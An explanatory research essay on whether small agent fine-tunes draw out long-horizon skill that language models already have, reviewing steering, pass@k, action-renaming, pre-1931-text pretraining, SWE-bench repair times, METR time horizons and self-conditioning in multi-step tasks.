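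In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a very small addition to a model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 real agent tasks in a command-line environment. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task four times, and a smaller model read the attempts. The researchers compared the smaller model's internal activity at similar moments in successful and failed attempts and averaged the differences into one fixed list of numbers. They then added this list to the smaller model's internal activity before each of its responses, without changing its weights.

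Steering raised the share of jobs Qwen3.6-27B completed from 33.7% to 39.3%, while fine-tuning it on the same 124 trajectories raised the share only to 36.0%. Steering also reduced the tokens the agent read per job from 595,000 to about 144,000. The added numbers were the same for every job and every step, so they can't have contained a plan for any particular job. They more likely changed something general, such as how the model responds to feedback. Written advice to revise assumptions and avoid useless repetition helped Qwen less than steering did and made another model, Gemma-4-31B, perform worse.

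This is the most direct evidence that a small intervention can bring out some agent skill, but it is weak. Qwen completed five more of the 89 jobs, which could be chance, although two other models improved by five and six jobs. Du and colleagues also built the steering numbers from attempts at the same benchmark they tested on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 54.5% of the jobs, so most of the gap between the two models remained.

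### Giving the untrained model a hundred attempts

If a skill is already there but unreliable, an untrained model should sometimes succeed by luck. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Researchers don't know *p*, so they usually record *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* of the recorded attempts, drawn at random, are all failures.

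Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, gives such figures for a small coding agent. He had Qwen 3 Coder 30B produce 400,000 trajectories on SWE-smith tasks, about 5.5 billion tokens, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Both teacher and students worked in mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line scaffold. The models resolved these percentages of the issues in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
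|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B before this training | 4.0 | 25.1 |
| The same model afterwards (mini-coder-4b) | 26.8 | 60.2 |
| The teacher, Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 33.2 | 67.4 |

The untrained model's successes came from a minority of issues. If it had had a 4% chance on every issue, it would have solved about 98% of them at least once in 100 attempts. It solved only a quarter of them, and about 16% of its attempts on that quarter succeeded.

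Some of the improvement could come from making these occasional successes dependable. This could account for at most 21 of the 23 points gained, because solving every issue in that quarter on every attempt would raise the one-attempt score from 4.0% to 25.1%. But on the 60.2% of issues that the trained model could solve within 100 attempts, its average attempt succeeded only about 45% of the time. If it did equally well on the issues that the untrained model could already solve occasionally, they account for only about 7 of the 23 points. Those issues were probably the easier ones, so the true figure is likely between 7 and 21 points, but working it out would require the results for each issue.

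The rest of the gain is harder to explain as a skill the model already had. The score for 100 attempts rose by 35 points, so the trained model could solve at least about 175 issues, out of 500, that the untrained model could not solve in 100 tries. By this test, the untrained model was not already able to make those repairs.

A hundred attempts is an arbitrary cutoff, though. An issue that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has only about a 10% chance of being solved in a hundred, but a 63% chance in a thousand. With enough attempts, even very unlikely solutions appear, and it would be strange to call all of them latent skills. On long tasks, a fairly small improvement at each step can also make many repairs that seemed impossible look like latent skills. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and every mistake is fatal. A model that gets 70% of its steps right has about an 8% chance of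 at least one success in 100 attempts, while one that gets 80% right has a 69% chance.

Formatting failures also make the test harder to interpret. A scaffold that expects commands in a certain form may reject everything a model writes, even if the model has correctly worked out what is wrong. Suppose a model would repair an issue half the time if it kept to the format, but it keeps to the format in only one attempt in a thousand. Its chance of success is then 0.05% per attempt, or about 5% over 100 attempts. Training on the format alone would make it look as though the model had learned to repair the issue. More attempts don't help if the model makes the same formatting mistake every time. A fairer comparison would give the untrained model a scaffold that tolerates formatting errors, or teach it the format first, and then count its successes. Shen and colleagues found that training a larger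 model, Qwen 3-32B, on tool calls alone did not help, which suggests that format was not the main obstacle for that model. This may not hold for a model with 4 billion parameters.

The training set also had about 80 times as many trajectories as SWE-smith's larger set. The results are good evidence that large-scale training on a teacher's work extends what a small model can do. They don't show whether the first 500 trajectories did this or mainly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes solve. The starting model had also been post-trained, so its 25.1% doesn't measure what it had learned from text prediction alone.

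### Renaming the actions

A model that has learned how to do a task should still manage it when the actions are renamed. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) test this with a method they call PIPE. They change only the actions' names and keep the tasks, the environment and the effect of each action the same. In one version, each new name is a near synonym, such as "press" for "click", and in the other it is a meaningless symbol. The prompt still explains what each action does, so an agent that reads the explanations has the information it needs.

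The largest drops were in the AgentLM models, which were trained on the AgentTuning trajectories described earlier. On the shopping task WebShop, AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. Scores for the versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters collapsed in the same way. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the new names than with the old, and GPT-4o-mini lost between 4 and 10 points. GPT-5-mini lost little with synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, so renaming can also hurt models without this training.

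The failures show that the trained agents had learned particular action names. In a version of WebShop where the only valid actions were "find" and "press", one agent kept trying to "click" despite repeated messages that the action was invalid. In ALFWorld, an agent kept writing "go to" after the command had changed to "navigate to". Agents without this training hardly ever used the old names, which they had no reason to know. An agent that ignores repeated error messages lacks one of the main abilities that long tasks require, whatever its score was under the old names.

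However, AgentLM started as Llama 2, not as a GPT model. Llama 2 is an older family of models that may already have been bad at following unfamiliar instructions, so the collapse could reflect a weak starting model as well as the trajectories.

Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second set of experiments. They took four Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested each before and after training on trajectories from AgentGym, a collection of agent environments. The scores for the largest, Qwen3-14B, with the two kinds of new name averaged, were:

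| Environment | Old names, before | Old names, after | New names, before | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 | 88.9 | 9.6 | 82.9 |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 54.6 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| ALFWorld | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| Maze | 100 | 32 | 100 | 22 |
| Wordle | 100 | 32 | 98 | 26 |

On WebShop, more than 90% of the gain remained after the names were changed. The model had clearly learned something about finding the right product, or had become able to use what it already knew. This is strong evidence against the view that trajectory training teaches only the surface of an interface. In SciWorld, about a third of the gain remained, and much less remained with symbols alone. In ALFWorld, a small gain became a loss. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also kept a large part of its gain on WebShop, though a smaller part than Qwen did.

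The results for the maze and the word game are harder to reconcile with the idea that the trajectories brought out a general ability to carry a task through. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved every maze and every word puzzle with the original names. Afterwards, it solved about a third. The smaller Qwen model declined in the same way. The training may have replaced the model's own good method with a worse one from the trajectories.

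To measure attachment to the old names more directly, Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for each action, with identical effects. For task *k* out of *K*, they counted uses of the old name, *n*<sub>old</sub>, and the new one, *n*<sub>new</sub>, and computed

IR = exp( (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log( (*n*<sub>old</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>new</sub> + 1) ) ).

A value of 1 means the agent had no preference. In ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM scored 15.5 and the largest 9.9, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. But both AgentLM models scored about 1 on WebShop, where their performance had collapsed, so a preference for the old names can't fully explain the collapse. More training sometimes helps. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data, its database score with the new names first fell and later recovered.

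PIPE also tests something slightly different from latent skill. A collapse shows that the trained behaviour depends on particular words, but the model may have had the skill all along and need those words to use it. If a gain survives the change in wording, the model may have already had the skill or learned it well during training. A collapse is still evidence against the claim that training activated a general competence at long tasks, because such a competence should not disappear when "click" is changed to "press".

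### What the tests imply for agent fine-tunes

Together, the tests suggest that small agent fine-tunes reveal some parts of the skill and teach others. The model mostly has the knowledge a repair requires before fine-tuning. A few hundred trajectories are far too few to supply it, and the parameter experiments show that much smaller additions can give access to knowledge a model already has. Fine-tuning probably also makes a model more consistent in using good steps that it previously found only occasionally. The untrained Qwen's occasional successes and the effect of steering on Terminal-Bench are both consistent with this explanation.

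The routine for turning good steps into a finished task is more likely to be partly new to the model. In some environments it depends on the wording of the commands, as one would expect if the model had copied it from a teacher. The evidence for latent competence is fairly good if the term means plan knowledge, reasonable if it means step choice, and weak if it means task completion.

This conclusion combines results from very different fine-tunes. AgentLM was trained on fewer than 2,000 trajectories and mini-coder on 400,000, and the password-locked models were not agents. Running all four tests on a single coding model, with checkpoints after 50, 500 and 5,000 trajectories, would give a much clearer answer. Even then, the tests would show only what the model could do before the fine-tune, not where it learned to do it. All these models had been trained on modern text about software and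 problem-solving, and most had also been post-trained, so a model trained only on text from before 1931 is a useful comparison.

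## Did the skill come from human text?

A model can have a skill before a small fine-tune without having learned it from human writing. Suppose an open base model occasionally fixes the refund bug when it gets a hundred attempts, and fixes it reliably after training on 500 trajectories. The fine-tune mostly made an existing skill reliable. But the developer may have included a million records of agents repairing software in the base model's training data. The model would then have learned the skill from those records, and its success would be little evidence about what a model learns by predicting what people write.

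Where the skill came from matters a great deal in the dispute between Barak and Christiano, which was about whether a text predictor picks up long-range skill that nobody trained it to have. A model trained on a million agent logs was trained in that skill, even though the training scored its predictions one token at a time. The source of the skill doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what an open model can do after a small fine-tune.

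### Where else the skill could have come from

The largest alternative to human text as a source of the skill is mid-training on synthetic trajectories. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on mid-training for agents, reports that developers have mostly relied on post-training to build coding agents. When developers move agent trajectories into mid-training, the model that other researchers treat as their starting point may already have been trained on them.

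Alibaba used about 300 billion tokens of synthesized behaviour to train its agent model, ROME. That equals 150,000 years of work at Barak and Edelman's rate for a worker, and is about 33,000 times as much text as the 491 trajectories in SWE-Gym. Synthetic repairs usually start from projects that people wrote, so such data can still contain a lot of human code. But a model produced the behaviour, including the choices of what to search for and when to run the tests.

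Much smaller amounts may be enough to affect a model. Tencent found that agentic mid-training made its small model Youtu-LLM a better agent, and that most of the gains came early in that stage. So even if agent records were only a minor part of a model's training mix, they could still be the source of a skill.

A model can also be trained on agent records without its developer planning it, because people now publish them. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) released 300,000 trajectories in which an agent worked on Python projects without running the code, and 13,000 in which it could run the code. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Alibaba model, generated all of them. Agent sessions also appear in bug reports and blog posts. It is hard to estimate how much of this reaches a typical pretraining set, since web crawlers often skip large data files. Still, people no longer write all the text on the internet,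 and a model trained on a recent copy of the web may have trained on many agent sessions.

The remaining source is the stronger model that wrote the fine-tuning data. A teacher's trajectory contains the teacher's plan for that task, much as ReAct's worked examples contained a person's plan. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* shows how much a teacher can add. Its 32-billion-parameter student, from the same Qwen2.5-Coder series as the students in SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, resolved 62.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.2% for SWE-smith's student of the same size. It also resolved 44.1% of the issues in other programming languages, although all its training trajectories were in Python. SWE-smith's student resolved 8.4% on a similar test. If the smaller fine-tune had already brought out all the skill the student had, a larger set of trajectories from a stronger teacher should not have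 helped this much.

Some of what a teacher model passes on to a student may have come from human text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models generated. But a current teacher has usually also been trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole tasks. A student can therefore learn habits that the teacher developed over long episodes, even though the student's own training scores only one token at a time.

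### What a base model can and cannot show

Readers could once largely infer from the name "base model" that a model's skills came from human text, because people had written nearly all the text it was trained on. Today a developer may use the name for any model it releases before the final stages of training, including one that has gone through mid-training.

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) had Kimi-K2, a stronger model, attempt the roughly 2,400 tasks in SWE-Gym, then trained two base models, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air, on the successful attempts. Qwen then resolved 43.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and GLM resolved 35.2%. Neither base model had prior chat training, unlike the models trained in the SWE-Gym paper.

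The result is good evidence that the two models had a great deal of relevant ability before the fine-tune. It is weak evidence that the ability came from human text, because a model that learned from programmers' discussions could get the same score as one that learned from synthetic agent data. Only a full account of the training data could show which happened, and developers of open models often publish the weights without the data. Qwen 2.5 is the better evidence of the two because it came out in 2024, when developers were only beginning to train models specifically as coding agents, though its training data could still have included text written by other models.

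Older base models avoid more of the problem. OpenAI trained GPT-4 base before large collections of agent logs existed, so whatever it could do as an agent came almost entirely from human text. METR's 5% success rate with GPT-4 base is one of the few measurements of such a model. But METR only prompted the model, and nobody has published results for it after fine-tuning on 500 trajectories. Outsiders cannot run that experiment because OpenAI never released the weights.

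Researchers can test this by fine-tuning older open models, such as the first versions of Llama, though a success would be easier to interpret than a failure. If an old model became a competent agent after a few hundred examples, most of the skill probably came from human text. If it failed, the cause could be its size, the small amount of code in its training data or its limited memory for long histories. Even a success would not rule out a contribution from the modern model that generated the training trajectories.

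### A model trained on text from before 1931

Another way to limit what a model could have learned is to train it on text from before the skill existed. Levine and colleagues trained talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. This dataset is smaller than the set of synthetic behaviour used for ROME.

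They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. According to the project's model page, talkie-lm, the twin is meant for controlled comparisons and has the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. On knowledge questions, talkie-1930 did worse, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

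The developer of mini-coder, who publishes models as ricdomolm, then fine-tuned both base models to repair software. According to the model cards, *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*, the developer trained each model on 100,000 trajectories from SWE-smith tasks, then tested it in mini-SWE-agent on 446 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| | talkie-1930-coder | talkie-web-coder |
|---|---|---|
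| Text used in pretraining | English from before 1931 | Modern web pages |
| Issues resolved in each run | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 31, 23, 23 |
| Average share resolved | 4.48% | 5.75% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.69 points | 1.04 points |

An agent that changes nothing scores zero on this benchmark, because each task includes at least one test that fails until someone fixes the issue. So the model made about 20 real repairs per run, even though its pretraining text came almost entirely from before the electronic computer. It is also very unlikely to have read the official fixes during pretraining, which removes one of the main worries about SWE-bench scores.

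The cutoff is not perfect. Levine and colleagues found that talkie-1930 knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, apparently because the filter let through modern documents with wrong dates, or modern introductions to old books. It could also have let through a few pages about computing, but they can't have taught the model much about programming. When Levine and colleagues showed such models a few Python functions and gave them a hundred attempts at each new problem, the only correct answers were one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

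### Two explanations for a gap of six repairs

One explanation is that the trajectories taught the models nearly everything they needed. Talkie-1930's pretraining text could not have covered Python, error messages or version control. The twin's pretraining text included material about software and some code, yet the twin resolved only about six more issues per run than talkie-1930. If web text had given the twin a substantial hidden ability to repair programs, 100,000 demonstrations should have been more than enough to reveal it.

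This is plausible because the fine-tune was too large to count as a small prompt for a skill that was already there. The trajectories may come from the 400,000 that Olmedo generated for mini-coder, which averaged just under 14,000 tokens. At that length, 100,000 of them would contain about 1.4 billion tokens, or 700 years of a worker's reading by Barak and Edelman's estimate. The fine-tune would then have added about one token for every 190 in talkie-1930's pretraining, while the larger SWE-smith fine-tune added less than one for every 20,000.

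The other explanation is that old prose gave talkie-1930 a general competence that the trajectories could build on. Engineering journals, court judgments and travel accounts describe many causes and effects, and many people who adjust their plans when something goes wrong. If skill at software repair depends mainly on that general competence and on the trajectories, two models with similar language ability should end up with similar scores, as these did.

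A small result from the Python test gives this explanation some support, because it came from prompting without fine-tuning. In one problem, talkie-1930 was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the code and changed the plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. They may be right, but a model with a hundred attempts is also fairly likely to guess that change.

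A stronger argument that the old prose helped is that 1.4 billion tokens is very little for a network of this size, about one for every nine parameters. A network that started from nothing would have to learn English, Python and the agent's routine from those tokens alone. Already knowing English probably helped talkie-1930 a good deal. However, a head start in planning is a much stronger claim, and the scores do not distinguish it from a head start in English.

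The scores also don't show that the two kinds of pretraining were equally useful. The best two runs of talkie-1930-coder matched the lower two of its twin, and a t-test on the run totals gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just under one point in favour of the old text to more than three points in favour of web text. At the upper end, the twin would resolve three-quarters more issues than talkie-1930-coder. The interval also reflects only repeated tests of one fine-tuned copy of each model. Fine-tuning again with the examples in a different order might have given somewhat different averages.

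Both scores are also close to zero, which can hide large differences in ability. The models may have resolved only the easiest issues, which need just a short search and a one-line change. If both models write code too poorly to complete a long repair, the twin could be much better at organising one and still score hardly any higher. Each model could also handle only about 33,000 tokens at a time in the evaluation, half the maximum length used in training. This limit may have cut off some of the longer attempts.

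Differences in text quality also complicate the comparison. Software transcribed the old books and newspapers from scanned pages, often badly. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Part of the twin's small lead could therefore come from the cleaner text rather than its content.

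The modern models in the mini-coder project suggest that earlier training can matter a lot. Olmedo's smallest model, based on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3, resolved 18.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified after training on 400,000 trajectories. It scored more than three times as high as the better talkie model, the web twin, with less than a seventh as many parameters. But it also had four times as many trajectories, and Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on vastly more text, much of it code and some of it synthetic. Its lead over the web twin therefore doesn't show how much of the skill came from human writing. The lead does count against a broad version of the first explanation, in which a fine-tune of this size makes the starting model unimportant.

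The experiment lacks a control that applies the same fine-tune to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If that network also resolved about 4% of the issues, pretraining on old prose would have contributed almost nothing. If it resolved none, pretraining on human text would have been necessary, though perhaps only to teach something as simple as English grammar. To test planning more directly, researchers could also teach both talkie models Python from ordinary code and textbooks until they wrote short programs equally well, and only then fine-tune them on trajectories.

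The number of trajectories should vary too. The model cards report only the result of the full fine-tune, and 100,000 examples can hide a large early difference between the models. If, for example, the twin needed 250 trajectories to make its first repairs and talkie-1930 needed 25,000, that would suggest that web text had prepared the twin for the job, whereas improvement at the same rate throughout would suggest that it had not.

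A larger pair of models would help with the low scores. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model could resolve a third of the issues after a modest fine-tune, the case that models learn general competence from human prose would be much stronger.

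### What people write down about planning

Models can probably learn some planning from human text. An engine repair manual puts the steps in order, explains which ones depend on others and warns about mistakes that are hard to undo. A software project's history links each reported fault to the change that fixed it, sometimes with weeks of discussion in between. After a serious failure, engineers often write a report, called a post-mortem, on what went wrong, what they first believed and which measures worked. Text from before 1931 has counterparts to all of these, such as cookbooks, patents and accounts of failed expeditions.

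But most of this writing describes work after it is finished, and the author has usually tidied it. After the programmer fixes the refund bug, the project's history contains the user's report and one change, with a note that refunds no longer count as purchases. The change also corrects the monthly summary. The history does not show that her first version broke the summary, that she found this out by running the tests, or that she spent three minutes in the wrong file. She probably never wrote down why she decided against rewriting the whole function, because the decision took a few seconds.

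A model trained on many such histories can learn what a complete repair looks like, including that a change in one place often requires another elsewhere. That is mostly plan knowledge. The model gets much less practice at deciding whether to adjust a change or abandon it when a test has just failed halfway through the repair. Post-mortems describe failures, but their writers already know the cause and so leave out many of the false leads. Forum threads are probably the best exception, because people post an error message, try a suggestion, report that it made things worse and try another, sometimes for days.

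Today's coding agents depend on steps that finished records omit. *daVinci-Dev* lists navigating a large codebase, understanding how files depend on each other, making edits, and running tests to check them. Unrecorded decisions probably matter too, since Shen and colleagues' student model gained nothing from tool calls without the teacher's reasoning. A project history contains even less than a list of tool calls, usually only the result.

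An early attempt to train models directly on human records had little success. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned two SWE-Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 19,000 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from 37 Python projects. The models read an issue with some of the relevant code and had to write the whole fix at once. They could resolve only the simplest issues in SWE-bench. SWE-Gym later produced a useful agent with about one-fortieth as many examples, 491 trajectories.

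The contrast is suggestive, but other differences could explain it. SWE-Llama started from Code Llama, an older and weaker model, and had no scaffold for searching the project or running tests. Since it couldn't see errors, its results can't be used to judge whether it had learned to recover from them. A fair comparison would train copies of one base model on equal amounts of finished human repairs, human debugging threads and agent trajectories, then test them all in the same loop. If the debugging threads worked nearly as well as the trajectories, that would indicate that people write down more of the repair process than appears in their project histories.

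## How long are the tasks that this evidence covers?

Most of the agents in the fine-tuning experiments fixed small bugs in Python projects. Whether their skill came from human text or from records of other agents, it counts as long-horizon skill only if those fixes were long tasks, which depends on how one measures length.

### Steps, text and working time

A task can be long in the number of steps an agent takes, the amount of text it reads and writes, or the time a skilled person would need. A task is often long by one measure and short by another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, a run can exceed 20 million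 tokens, although each decision is simple.

The number of steps also depends on how well the agent works. The same paper notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long trajectory may only reflect the agent's failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such agents, focuses mainly on tasks that outgrow a single context window (the text a model can read at once) or a single uninterrupted attempt. By that standard, the successful SWE-Gym trajectories are short, averaging about 18,600 tokens.

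The time a person needs for a task is a useful measure of its length because it doesn't change with the agent's performance. But it can make repetitive work look more demanding than it is. A person moving one disk per second would need about twelve days without a break to finish the million-step puzzle, even though every move follows the same rule.

### How long SWE-bench repairs take people

When OpenAI put together SWE-bench Verified, it asked 93 Python developers to review issues from the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that they also estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it. They had time to get to know each project first, and they assumed a developer who was able to find the solution. The 500 issues divide as follows:

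| Estimated working time | Issues | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | Under 1 |

The repairs also change few lines of code. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the human solutions changed an average of 5 lines for issues under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those under an hour, and 50 lines for those between one and four hours.

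These estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the issues rated under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to correct the estimates in general, and the engineers may not have known the projects. Even if most of the estimates are several times too low, a typical issue would still take less than a working day.

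The before-and-after scores in SWE-Gym, SWE-smith, SERA and mini-coder all come from this benchmark. A model that resolved every issue that takes a person under 15 minutes, and no others, would score 39.2%. That is well above the 20.6% of SWE-Gym's best student and almost equal to the 40.2% of SWE-smith's. The students probably resolved some of the longer issues as well, but their total scores don't show this. A model could score 91% without resolving any issue that takes a person more than an hour.

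Long issues are rare in the benchmark partly because they are hard to test fairly. In the original SWE-bench, about 22% of issues were estimated to take an hour or more. OpenAI first discarded every issue with an unclear description or unfair tests, then kept as many of the remaining long issues as it could, but they made up only 9%. Anyone who builds training tasks with automatic checks is likely to have the same problem, so the trajectories that students learn from probably also come mostly from short tasks.

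Code that passes the tests may still need work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 agent-written changes to software projects by hand and estimated that those that passed the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work before a project could accept them. The original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the whole job. METR (2026) later asked maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review agents' solutions, and found that many solutions that pass the tests would not be accepted.

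### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons cover a much wider range of lengths. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Agents then attempt each task, usually six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the first paper on the method, used SWE-bench Verified and its estimated times to check the main result.

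According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This sense of task length is much more relevant to the dispute about long-horizon competence than a count of steps or tokens.

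The table shows how the horizon has grown:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four values come from estimates that METR published in January 2026. In March it corrected a calculation error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added Mythos, an Anthropic model, and its tracker listed nothing newer at the start of September 2026.

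METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. The upper end of the interval for Mythos is more than six times the lower end, so the estimate mainly shows that Mythos can do many of the longest tasks in the set.

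A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace two days of an experienced employee's work. The people METR hires have never seen the project, so they need more time than someone who works on it every day. The tasks are well specified, are scored automatically and come mostly from software, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

Still, AIs can often finish a job that would take a newcomer a day or more, at least in software. This partly answers the question that Barak and his questioner left open in 2022, whether AIs in 2026 could work mostly on their own for long periods.

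METR's time-horizon series is much weaker evidence about pretraining. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon grew by a factor of at least 270. Over the same period, developers enlarged their models, added agent records to mid-training, trained models by reinforcement learning on whole tasks and improved the scaffolds. The series can't separate the effects of these changes. Even GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon belongs to a post-trained model. In an earlier METR experiment, GPT-4 base completed 5% of a different set of tasks, but that result doesn't provide a time horizon. Heavy agent training could account for most of the growth, or it could have made a skill from pretraining usable.

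### From reliable steps to long tasks

A large increase in horizon does not have to come from a new ability. If any mistake is fatal and each step succeeds independently, Barak and Edelman's formula gives a chance of *p*<sup>*n*</sup> of completing *n* steps, with *p* now standing for the chance that a step succeeds. To find the length that the model completes half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

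*n* ln(*p*) = ln(0.5), so *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

A model that gets 90% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 7 steps without a mistake. At 99%, it can do 69 steps with the same chance of success, and at 99.9% it can do 693. When mistakes are rare, the number of steps *n* is close to 0.69 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of steps the model gets right, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

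Under the formula, if all the issues had the same number of steps, the rise from 7% to 40.2% in SWE-smith would mean that fine-tuning made the tasks its student could complete half the time about 2.9 times longer (ln(0.07) / ln(0.402)). This improvement is useful but tiny compared with the growth from GPT-4 to Mythos. Some of that larger growth could also come from better reliability. If one step corresponded to one minute of human work, GPT-4 would have made a fatal mistake at about 18% of steps and Mythos at no more than 0.07%.

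However, METR's results show that random mistakes at a constant rate can't be the whole explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time to be 2 hours and 17 minutes, so under the formula it should have succeeded at each of these tasks roughly half the time. With six attempts per task, it would have succeeded every time on fewer than 7% of the tasks and failed every time on fewer than 5%. GPT-5 seems to have lacked something that particular tasks required, and making fewer random mistakes would not have supplied it.

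### When the model already has the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of constant reliability directly. They measured execution, or how well a model carries out a plan, separately from its ability to make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words were the plan, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the task needed.

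The researchers first tested Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

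Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The growing text might have confused the models, or their own mistakes might have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Using a larger model did not prevent it.

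They suggest the effect comes from how language models learn. A text predictor learns to continue text in the same manner, so another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a series of wrong sums. People, in contrast, usually get better at a repetitive job with practice. If the suggestion is right, pretraining may supply many of the skills a long task needs, along with a habit that interferes with them.

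Qwen 3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Alibaba had trained them to reason by reinforcement learning, which may have favored correct answers over likely continuations. The scaffold also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped. In models that did not reason, removing the earlier history reduced the problem, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve it. The system used on the million-step puzzle avoided the problem in a similar way, by making a new model call for every move.

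Reasoning also increased the number of steps that a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, could do more than a hundred. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If any single mistake made the final answer wrong, and mistakes were equally likely at each step, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

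Adding numbers is very different from repairing software. The test gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake, and a model could in theory add many numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues accept that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for real work. They also report self-conditioning in ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, so the effect is not limited to addition.

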